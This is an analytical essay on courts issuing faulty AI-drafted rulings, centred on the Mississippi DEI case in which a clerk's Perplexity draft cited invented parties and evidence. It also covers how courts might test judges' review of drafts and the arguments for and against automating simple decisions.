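Judges in Pakistan and Brazil are instructed to review AI drafts carefully. Pakistan's Supreme Court told judges to verify JudgeGPT's references, course lecturers taught them how, and the footnotes made it fairly easy. These precautions are sensible, and judges who took the course moved towards safer uses, but there are no published figures on how often they opened the footnotes. Judges in Shenzhen are expected to revise the AI's reasons, but it is unclear how much they do. Russia has announced a target for the number of drafts, but not for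 the number of errors judges should find in them.

Mehmood and colleagues could learn more about how Pakistani judges use AI drafts without running a new experiment, because they have the chat histories and thousands of opinions by the same judges. Where a judge asked JudgeGPT to write a ruling and later submitted that ruling for the course, they could compare the two texts to see what she changed. Someone would also have to read the case file to tell whether she changed the right things.

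## What happens when a judge signs a faulty AI draft

In July 2025, the lawyers on both sides of a Mississippi lawsuit found that a federal judge's order did not match the case file. The order named plaintiffs who had never sued and cited evidence that nobody had filed. A law clerk had used an AI tool to draft it. The dispute that followed lasted 15 months and produced an unusually full public record of what courts do after a judge issues a faulty AI draft.

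### The Mississippi order

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Jackson, granted them a temporary restraining order, which stopped the state from enforcing the law until he could hear more.

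Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the errors in the ruling. It named eleven plaintiffs, including the Mississippi Library Association, who had never been parties to the case, and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It quoted the statute as containing four phrases, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it. It cited sworn declarations from four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist". It also stated without evidence that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law.

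The wrong names were embarrassing, but the invented evidence was more serious. To block a law in an emergency, a judge has to find that the plaintiffs will probably be harmed otherwise, and cancelled programmes and sworn declarations are the kind of evidence that would support that finding.

Two days later the state's lawyers, after consulting the plaintiffs, asked Wingate to correct the order, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* (2025). The next day the court took the order off the public docket and posted a corrected version, backdated to 20 July. The state asked the court to restore the original to the docket, marked as superseded. Wingate refused and called the errors "clerical". Later in August he issued a preliminary injunction that incorporated the corrected order by reference and blocked parts of the law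 while the case continued.

Judge Wingate gave no explanation until a senator asked for one. In October 2025, Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to two federal judges about orders that their chambers had allegedly drafted with AI and hardly verified (Magnolia Tribune, *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order*, 2025). Grassley's (2025) letter to Wingate listed the invented parties, quotations and declarations. Wingate (2025) replied through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts that a law clerk had used an AI tool called Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket. He wrote that an early draft was then docketed without his chambers' usual review. By "clerical", he explained, he had meant that someone failed to confirm certain information, not that the "core legal reasoning"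 was wrong.

The appeals court later relied on this letter for its account of how the errors arose. The parties would have struggled to get the same information, because the last of the *Morgan* rulings protects judges from questions about how they reached a decision. Grassley got an answer because he asked publicly and the judge chose to reply.

In the letter, Wingate did not say whether he had read the draft before it went out in his name. If somebody had merely posted the wrong file, one would expect a reviewed version to have existed, or at least expect the replacement to be checked carefully, since the state had just listed the errors. But the replacement still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent case attributed to another federal appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation in July 2025, according to Robinson (2026) in *5th Circuit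 reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. It was still in the order in October, when Wingate described his chambers' citation checks to the Senate, and in August 2026, when the appeals judges heard the case. A draft mistakenly issued without review can explain the first order, but not why the replacement still cited an invented case.

### What the appeals court held

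The state appealed the injunction to the federal Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. Before the hearing, the three appeals judges told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether the case should go to a different district judge, "especially in light of the use of AI", according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the state wanted a new judge partly because of the flawed order. One appeals judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Brewer (2026) in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

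On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the court vacated the injunction and sent the case back to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion, and another judge joined it. Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with its last paragraph, which contains the orders. All three judges therefore supported the result, but only two endorsed the scathing language about a "botch job".

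Part of the opinion concerns ordinary legal error. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's earlier decision in *Moody*, a judge hearing a claim that a whole law violates free speech should work out everything the law covers, then ask whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026) quotes Smith's complaints that Wingate had dismissed this test as a formality and assumed that the plaintiffs were right about the books and programmes at risk. A judge can make that mistake without using AI, and it would normally be enough for an appeals court to overturn his injunction. The appeals court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

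Taking the case away from Wingate was a much rarer step, and the AI draft mattered more to that decision. According to Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the court considered whether the judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside his earlier views, whether sending the case back to him would lower public esteem for the courts, and whether a new judge would be worth the extra work. Smith's main evidence on the judge's state of mind was that Wingate had removed the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. Smith also thought a judge would understandably be tempted, after such an embarrassment, to try to prove his original view right. Applying a second test, the court found that "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings", as quoted in Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center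 Stage* (2026).

In pointing out the missing explanation, Smith came close to asking whether the order was a rubber stamp. Wingate maintained that the false material had not affected his reasoning. If that is true, he would have blocked the law without the four declarations and the three universities, and it is unclear what evidence he did rely on. There may be a good answer, since the real plaintiffs had also made claims about how the law would harm them, but Wingate did not give one when he issued the replacement, as he needed to.

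The court seems to have decided very little about AI drafting itself. Its reasons for vacating the injunction and reassigning the case would also apply if a careless clerk had made everything up by hand. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to suit a policy agenda, but this was a jibe rather than a finding, because Wingate had admitted to AI use only in the July order. Little in the court's reasoning forbids judges from using AI to write up their own decisions, as Rodriguez sometimes does in the same circuit.

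The state won the appeal after parts of its law had been blocked for more than a year. The plaintiffs, who wrote none of the false material and helped get it corrected, lost their injunction and must start again before a new judge. They might have lost the injunction anyway, given the legal errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs' lawyer, the blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for seeking a rehearing, or after the court refused one.

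### Faulty orders in other courts

The other judge Grassley wrote to, who sits in New Jersey, withdrew an order in 2025 after a lawyer in the case pointed out errors in it. He too told the senator that a staff member had used AI and that the decision had gone out without the usual review, according to MyJoyOnline. Grassley called both orders "error-ridden".

In a Georgia murder case, the prosecutor apparently drafted the trial judge's order denying the defendant, Payne, a new trial. On appeal, Chief Justice Nels Peterson of the state's Supreme Court told the prosecutor that the order cited at least five cases that don't exist. At least five more citations did not support the point they were cited for, and three of those included invented quotations. The prosecutor replied that the order she had submitted had since been revised. Peterson answered that the nonexistent cases were also in her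 own earlier brief. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) reports the exchange and links to the 33-page order and the 37-page proposal.

This looks like the Harris County practice with AI added, except that the invented cases made the likely copying easy to spot, since a judge and a prosecutor are unlikely to make up the same ones independently. In *Campos v. Munoz*, a 2026 California case, a judge similarly failed to check citations supplied by the parties before signing an order.

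An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator from the State Bureau of Investigation that he had used ChatGPT for research and had himself drafted an order with two citations to nonexistent cases, according to Dechert. So a judge who writes his own orders can still sign a faulty one, at least if he relies on a chatbot for the law.

| | Who drafted | Who signed | How the fault came to light | What the litigants got | What happened to the judge |
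|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | A law clerk, with Perplexity | A federal district judge | Both sides noticed invented parties and evidence, and an invented case came up on appeal | A corrected order within three days, then a vacated injunction and a new judge | Lost the case but received no sanction from the appeals court |
| New Jersey | The judge's chambers, where a staff member used AI | A federal district judge | A lawyer in the case pointed out errors | Withdrawal of the order | Had to answer questions from a senator |
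| Georgia | Apparently the prosecutor, with later revisions | A state trial judge | The Chief Justice raised it at the hearing of the appeal | No ruling at the time of the hearing | No action reported |
| Oklahoma | The judge, after research with ChatGPT | The same judge | He admitted it to a state investigator | Not reported | Faced an investigation |

Lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to the bar, as Robinson points out, whereas the judge in Mississippi lost one case. One reason for the difference is that a judge who could be fined for mistakes might start to rule cautiously for fear of whoever imposes the fines. But the difference meant that the litigants in Mississippi bore most of the burden, through delay and a second round of argument.

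### Why the number of scandals says little about review

None of these judges found the fault before issuing the order. We can conclude almost nothing from this about judges in general, because the public learns of a faulty draft only when a judge signs it and someone later notices the fault.

The number of public scandals can be a misleading measure of how carefully judges read AI drafts. Suppose judges sign 10,000 AI drafts a year without reading them. If 2% of the drafts cite a case that doesn't exist, and someone checks and complains about a tenth of those, the public hears of 20 scandals. If the court then buys a system that invents cases in only 0.2% of drafts, the number falls to two. Officials may well conclude that judges have become more careful, even though the judges still don't read the drafts.

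The number of scandals can also rise without any change in what judges do. If lawyers start checking every order with software that looks for fake citations, and complaints follow in half of the affected cases instead of a tenth, the original 20 scandals become 100.

Errors in the Mississippi ruling were about as likely to be caught as a court's errors ever are. Any party would notice a stranger's name in the list of plaintiffs, the state's Attorney General was on one side and civil liberties lawyers were on the other, and reporters were following the case. Yet the citation to *Cousins* stayed for 13 months after a newspaper first questioned it. The Los Angeles cardholder's case has no such readers. Courts can therefore go without proper review for a long time if their rulings look normal. The Louisiana court did so for 12 years with stock rulings far cruder than anything a language model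 would write.

The scandals are better evidence about the individual rulings. A citation to a nonexistent case almost proves that whoever signed the order did not look it up, but the judge may still have studied the file for days and skipped a citation on a point of law he thought he knew. The false declarations in Mississippi are stronger evidence that the judge did not read the file, because they were supposed to be part of it.

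Courts also risk designing their safeguards around the errors that made the news. Wingate told the Senate that a second law clerk now reviews every draft before he receives it, and that his staff print all the cited cases from a legal database and attach them. The printouts should catch a case like *Cousins*, but the second clerk would catch the 11 extra plaintiffs or the four missing declarations only by comparing the draft with the file. Both steps also add to the staff's checking rather than the judge's. That may be a sensible division of labour, but a judge who receives a draft with the printouts and a second clerk's approval has, if anything, more reason to sign it quickly.

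### Judge or staff

In his letter, Wingate accepted that it was his job "to ensure the veracity of all cases cited", but he attributed the errors to the posting of an unreviewed draft. He also said that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct, and he mentioned his "very busy docket".

The case for going easier on the judge has some merit. No federal judge can personally verify every line that leaves chambers, and courts employ law clerks with that in mind. A clerk's use of AI also changes which errors the judge needs to look for, since few human clerks would invent four witnesses. If the clerk doesn't mention the AI tool, the judge won't know to check for that kind of error. Wingate did not say whether he knew about the tool at the time.

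The parties cannot hold a clerk to account, so if a judge could answer a complaint by blaming the staff, nobody would be accountable to the parties. The judge hires the clerks, decides whether they may use AI and controls which rulings are issued. Judge Wingate introduced a second review immediately after the mistake, so he presumably could have done so before.

Excusing the judge would also give judges a reason to delegate more, starting with the difficult cases, because they could blame the clerk, the prosecutor or the software. German judges could avoid blame in a similar way by sending files to a law faculty. The exchange in Georgia suggests how this might work in practice. A prosecutor said that someone had revised her draft, but the Chief Justice found the same false cases in the prosecutor's brief. If the signing judge is responsible for the text, nobody has to sort out who wrote which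 part.

A more serious objection is that the rule can get a judge blamed for a system she doesn't control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A judge could fit that description well if her court brings in AI drafts and doubles its targets. She can't read 55 pages in four minutes, and punishing her for a wrong date on one of them wouldn't give her more time. It might even help the officials who set that pace, since the public would see that someone had been punished for the mistake.

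How far a heavy workload excuses a judge depends on whether she could have checked the draft in the time she had. In the Mississippi case, being too busy is a poor excuse. Comparing the parties with the front of the complaint, searching a statute for four phrases and looking for four declarations on the docket would take perhaps half an hour, which is little for an order that suspended a state law. By the time the judge issued the replacement order, he was also no longer under emergency time pressure, and the state's lawyers had done much of the checking for him. In the Los Angeles debt cases the excuse is much better, and the responsibility belongs largely to whoever decides how many attorneys the court employs.

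A judge can also answer for a ruling without being punished. If she learns that her order contains invented material, she can leave the original on the docket marked as withdrawn, and say what was false and whether the result still stands without it. Wingate said he removed the first order because people without lawyers might cite it. That is a fair concern, but a clear label would have addressed it. Smith wrote that his court was "lucky" to have a copy of the order, which it had only because the state had attached one to a later motion.

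An overloaded judge could go further and state in the ruling that she had no time to check the facts in the draft. That would be honest, but few judges will do it because it would give the losing party a ground of appeal.

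## How a judge's review could be tested, and the case for doing without it

A court can arrange the work so that checking is easier to do and harder to fake, and it can test how well its judges check without waiting for one to admit that she had no time. No court seems to have published results from trying any of the safeguards below on complete AI-drafted rulings, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

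### Deciding before the draft appears

The court's software could withhold the draft until the judge enters a provisional outcome and the fact that decides it. In the cardholder's case, she would type "refuse, last payment January 2021" before seeing what the AI proposed. This would protect her from anchoring, which can be strong. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, cite a laboratory study in which an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did.

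If the court kept the judge's first entry, the draft and the signed ruling, it could also count how often judges change their minds after reading a draft and assess whether they were right to. The appeals judge who wondered when Rodriguez had consulted AI could have checked such a record.

A judge could most easily evade this safeguard by typing "grant" every time. She would rarely look wrong, because only 4% of the judgments in the Los Angeles audit should have been refused outright. Requiring her to name the deciding fact makes evasion harder, because she has to find the date first.

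A judge's honest first answer may still be wrong, and the AI's draft may then reinforce it. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman quote a warning from the Shenzhen research that judges "can easily overlook errors that align with their decisions". The court could reduce this risk by having the AI write its draft without seeing the judge's entry. The draft would then sometimes differ from her entry, giving her a reason to go back to the file.

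### Putting the evidence beside each finding

Software can also be designed to include a finding only with a quotation that the judge can open in the original document. In the Los Angeles experiment, law students who received cited recommendations worked faster and more accurately than those who did not. But a genuine quotation from the company's declaration does not reveal the bank statement that contradicts it.

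Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman recommend addressing that problem by highlighting passages within the full document and showing several answers side by side. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but an ordinary chat window shows only one answer. If three drafts out of ten put the last payment in 2021, the judge knows to check that date in the file. Comparing drafts won't help if the scanning software misread the date, because all ten would repeat the mistake.

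Their main examples are two opinions by Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who asked chatbots, among other things, whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". They argue that better tools would have exposed weaknesses in his method. Their argument is reasonable, but a judge who has hours to spend on one word is in a very different position from an attorney who has four minutes for 55 pages.

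### Planting errors in practice files

The most direct way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch is to give them drafts that contain known errors. A court could take closed cases, have experienced lawyers agree on the right answers, and alter some of the drafts by changing a date or leaving out a document. Reviewers would then get the altered drafts mixed with sound ones.

Suppose a judge catches 40 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 80%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the catch rate and n is the number of planted errors. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 11 percentage points, so her true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. A colleague who caught 35 might be just as careful, because the 10-point difference between their rates has a margin of error of about 17 points.

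Narrowing one judge's margin of error to five percentage points would take about 246 planted errors. If only one practice file in five contained an error, so that she didn't learn to expect one in every file, she would have to review 1,230 files. At ten minutes each, that is 205 hours, or about an eighth of her working year.

A court can get a precise figure with much less testing per judge by pooling the judges' results. Twenty judges with 50 errors each give 1,000 errors and a margin of about 2.5 points. The pooled figure can hide large differences between judges, since 80% could mean that every judge catches four errors in five, or that 16 judges catch everything and four catch nothing. But 50 errors are plenty to identify a judge who catches nothing.

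The court must also count how many sound drafts each judge rejects. Otherwise a judge who refuses everything gets a perfect score.

The test's biggest weakness is that people look harder when they know they are being tested, so it measures what judges can do, which may be much better than what they usually do. Slipping the altered files in among live cases would be more realistic, but the judges would have to agree to it, and the court would have to stop the false rulings before anyone received them. Designers may also plant only the errors they can imagine, so a court should copy mistakes that its AI system has actually made.

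Courts would need somewhere to run such tests. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure test environment, controlled by the judiciary, where courts could try out the most advanced models. It would be a natural place to collect the models' mistakes before judges rely on those models.

### Deciding some cases twice

A court can have a second reviewer decide a random sample of real cases again to find errors that nobody thought to plant. The reviewer works from the file, without seeing the draft or the first ruling. At the 14 minutes a case that the audit took, reviewing 300 of Los Angeles's 30,000 requests would take about 70 hours a year. If 12 of the 300 judgments turned out to be wrong, the court could estimate its error rate at 4%, give or take about two percentage points.

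The two answers will often differ for reasons unrelated to AI. If reviewers agreed on the payment date and time limit as often as those in the Los Angeles audit, a sample of 300 would produce about 36 disagreements on that point alone, and someone would have to settle them. If a case depends on whether a witness lied, the second judge would also have to hear the witness.

Using another language model to settle the disagreements would be cheap but risky. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and had a language model grade the answers. The grading model's marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks.

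Deciding cases twice measures how often rulings are wrong, but it doesn't directly measure judges' review. It might well have missed the problem in Louisiana, where judges signed denials without reading them, because new panels confirmed nearly all of those denials.

### Reading logs and limits on caseloads

Utah's warrant records show that a log of reading time can expose a judge who could not have read what she signed. But once judges know that someone is timing them, they can leave a file open during lunch. A log of edits is as easy to satisfy, since a judge can change a title or a few adjectives, as some in Harris County did.

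Logs can also threaten judges' independence. A justice minister who dislikes a judge's bail decisions could publish her reading times and call her lazy, while ignoring a quicker judge whose rulings the minister likes. A court could reduce this danger by showing individual results only to the judge herself, publishing totals, and letting an appeal court open the log for a particular case. These limits would make it harder to discipline a judge who never reads the drafts, but I doubt many countries would be wise to give politicians individual judges' results.

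A limit on cases per judge addresses the cause of much hurried reading. It needs funding, because if 30,000 cases arrive each year and the judges may decide only 20,000, the queue grows by 10,000 a year. HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases* reports that England and Wales had more than 79,600 criminal cases waiting at the end of 2025 and could have 100,000 by 2028. A stricter limit there would mean longer waits for victims and for defendants who may be innocent. A light caseload also does not guarantee careful reading, as the Louisiana judges showed.

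### Telling the parties and offering a fresh hearing

A court could send both sides the AI draft and have a judge decide the case afresh if either side asks, much as American district judges review the disputed parts of a magistrate judge's recommendation.

*Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes a California appeal court in Riverside that already works in a similar way without AI. In every appeal, it sends a tentative opinion to the parties, who argue about it a month or two later. Ehrlich, a lawyer who has appeared there, says the judges sometimes discuss the tentative opinion as if none of them had written it. He imagines a court that tells the lawyers its AI has proposed a result and asks them what the analysis got wrong. He thinks this might improve the argument, because lawyers would no longer have to guess what the court was thinking.

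Offering a fresh hearing on request should work well where both sides have lawyers. But in the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants respond. If the same share of the roughly 1,200 people wrongly given judgments each year asked for a fresh hearing, about 72 would get one. A clear notice with a box to tick might persuade more people to ask, but some will never receive it, and others will assume they owe the money and have no defence.

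### The case for an openly automated decision

All of these safeguards make sense only if the judge's review is worth improving. If AI becomes more accurate than hurried people, their review could make its rulings worse. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 rulings and gets 200 wrong. The judge catches a fifth of the errors, or 40, but wrongly overrules 1% of the 9,800 correct drafts, or 98. That leaves 258 wrong rulings, 58 more than without review. She would have to catch about half of the AI's errors just to offset the ones she introduced. In the Los Angeles experiment, students who reviewed the tool's answers scored only a point higher than the tool did alone.

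Nominal review also delays the ruling and gives people false comfort. A losing party who sees a judge's signature may assume that a judge considered her case, and a higher court may defer to the findings for the same reason. A ruling openly issued by software would get no such deference. The losing party could have a free appeal to a judge who decides the case afresh, before anyone deducts money from her wages.

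This might even help people who never appeal. If software wrongly granted 2% of the Los Angeles requests instead of 4%, about 600 people a year would avoid a judgment the court should have refused, without having to do anything.

Some senior judges are willing to consider something like this for simple decisions. According to *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, the senior English judge Geoffrey Vos said in 2024 that using AI for largely mechanical decisions, such as calculating damages for lost earnings, would probably save time and money. He also called for a debate on whether it would violate human rights. In Estonia, officials supervise a partly automated system for money claims of up to €7,000. A court in Frankfurt has tested structured drafts for air passengers' claims, and Taiwan has tested complete draft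 judgments in drink-driving and fraud cases. People supervise or finish the work in all three places, so none of these systems tests fully automated decisions.

### How AI models have done against judges

The argument for automation depends on AI being more accurate than judges, and the best-known comparison began with a model that is now old. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o's answers depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, as law students' answers had in the earlier experiment. By contrast, the judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy for the defendant and not on precedent.

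The researchers tried several times to make the model behave more like the judges. They even told it to consider sympathy, according to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which an AI system drafted and they edited. The model's responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 which state's law should apply to a hypothetical car accident, a question 61 federal judges had considered. Wyoming applied the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota used a looser standard that, on the researchers' reading, pointed to the state where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time and the judges did so 52% of the time, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but the older GPT-4.1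 scored 50%.

The judges may have been making mistakes, or they may have been avoiding a result they thought unjust. Posner and Saran see the apparent weakness of human judges as a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad decision. The second experiment supports this explanation less than the first, since the judges did not favour the more sympathetic person. They may have preferred one state's law because it seemed better, whoever benefited. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* reports that the original experiment's designers acknowledge they can't separate that preference from the effect of having a strict rule or a loose standard. The case also had eight versions, and on average fewer than eight judges saw each one.

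A perfect score on one legal question also doesn't mean that a model is reliable on others. On Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard*, which ranks models on a set of legal tasks, the same Gemini 3 Pro scores 87%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scores 88.6%. The models in the Polish exam did far worse, averaging 72% for factual accuracy and getting the legal reasoning right less than 40% of the time. In one comment, the examiners said an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". That exam dates from 2025, so current models may do better, but a Polish court should not rely on results from Wyoming.

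The car accident test also gave the model the facts, so it provides little evidence of whether a model would find the right date in the cardholder's file. A court that wanted to automate decisions like hers could learn much more by deciding a random sample of its own cases twice. Without that kind of evidence, the court has no good basis for dropping the judge's review either.

### Consent, mercy, accountability and new law

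Even if AI rulings proved more accurate, one reason to keep a human judge would be that the parties may not have agreed to anything else. Private arbitration, in which the parties choose someone other than a court to decide their dispute, avoids this problem in principle. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) promotes automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and cheap, and the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform. Two companies that knowingly choose such a service have little to complain about. Consent is much weaker when a bank put the arbitration clause in a cardholder's small print, and it is absent when a company sues someone in court.

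According to HackerNoon, Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on judicial independence, goes further and says the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge. An easy appeal to a judge might satisfy that requirement, depending on whether "access" means that a judge is available or that a judge decides. I think the first reading is defensible for a small debt but hard to accept for a prison sentence.

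Mercy is a stronger argument for a human judge in some cases than in others. Ehrlich writes that people want a judge to have a conscience, and to look for another way when the rules lead to an unacceptable result. He thinks AI can handle most routine cases but entirely lacks this ability. But a case can look routine until someone notices what the ruling would do to the person who loses. Judges also show mercy unevenly, as the harsher bail conditions for Black defendants in Kentucky suggest. And the cardholder doesn't need mercy, because a strict reading of the law favours her.

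In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner said that in a close case he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People can also argue with software's answer, perhaps more freely. But a judge can be ashamed of a decision and may therefore decide the next case differently.

Accountability seems like the strongest reason to keep the judge's signature, though the losing party often gets less of it than she might expect. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that the judge had left a ruling entirely to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case because judges are immune from such lawsuits. She did not decide whether the allegation was true or whether the law allows judges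 to do this. The man could still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. He could also appeal an openly automated ruling, but there would be no judge to discipline. The court would need to name the official who approved the system and can switch it off, and hold that official accountable for its error rate.

The last argument concerns how the law changes. Judges develop the law by deciding cases that earlier rulings didn't cover, and a system built on past rulings may keep following one after it is out of date. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told The Verge, in *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), that it is "unclear and undocumented" how AI systems deal with changing precedent. Default judgments set no precedents, so automating them would do little harm in this respect. But trial judges who see hundreds of similar files can notice that a company keeps using the same defective declaration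 and start asking for better evidence. If software decided those cases, appeal judges would see only the few that somebody appealed, and might never notice the pattern.
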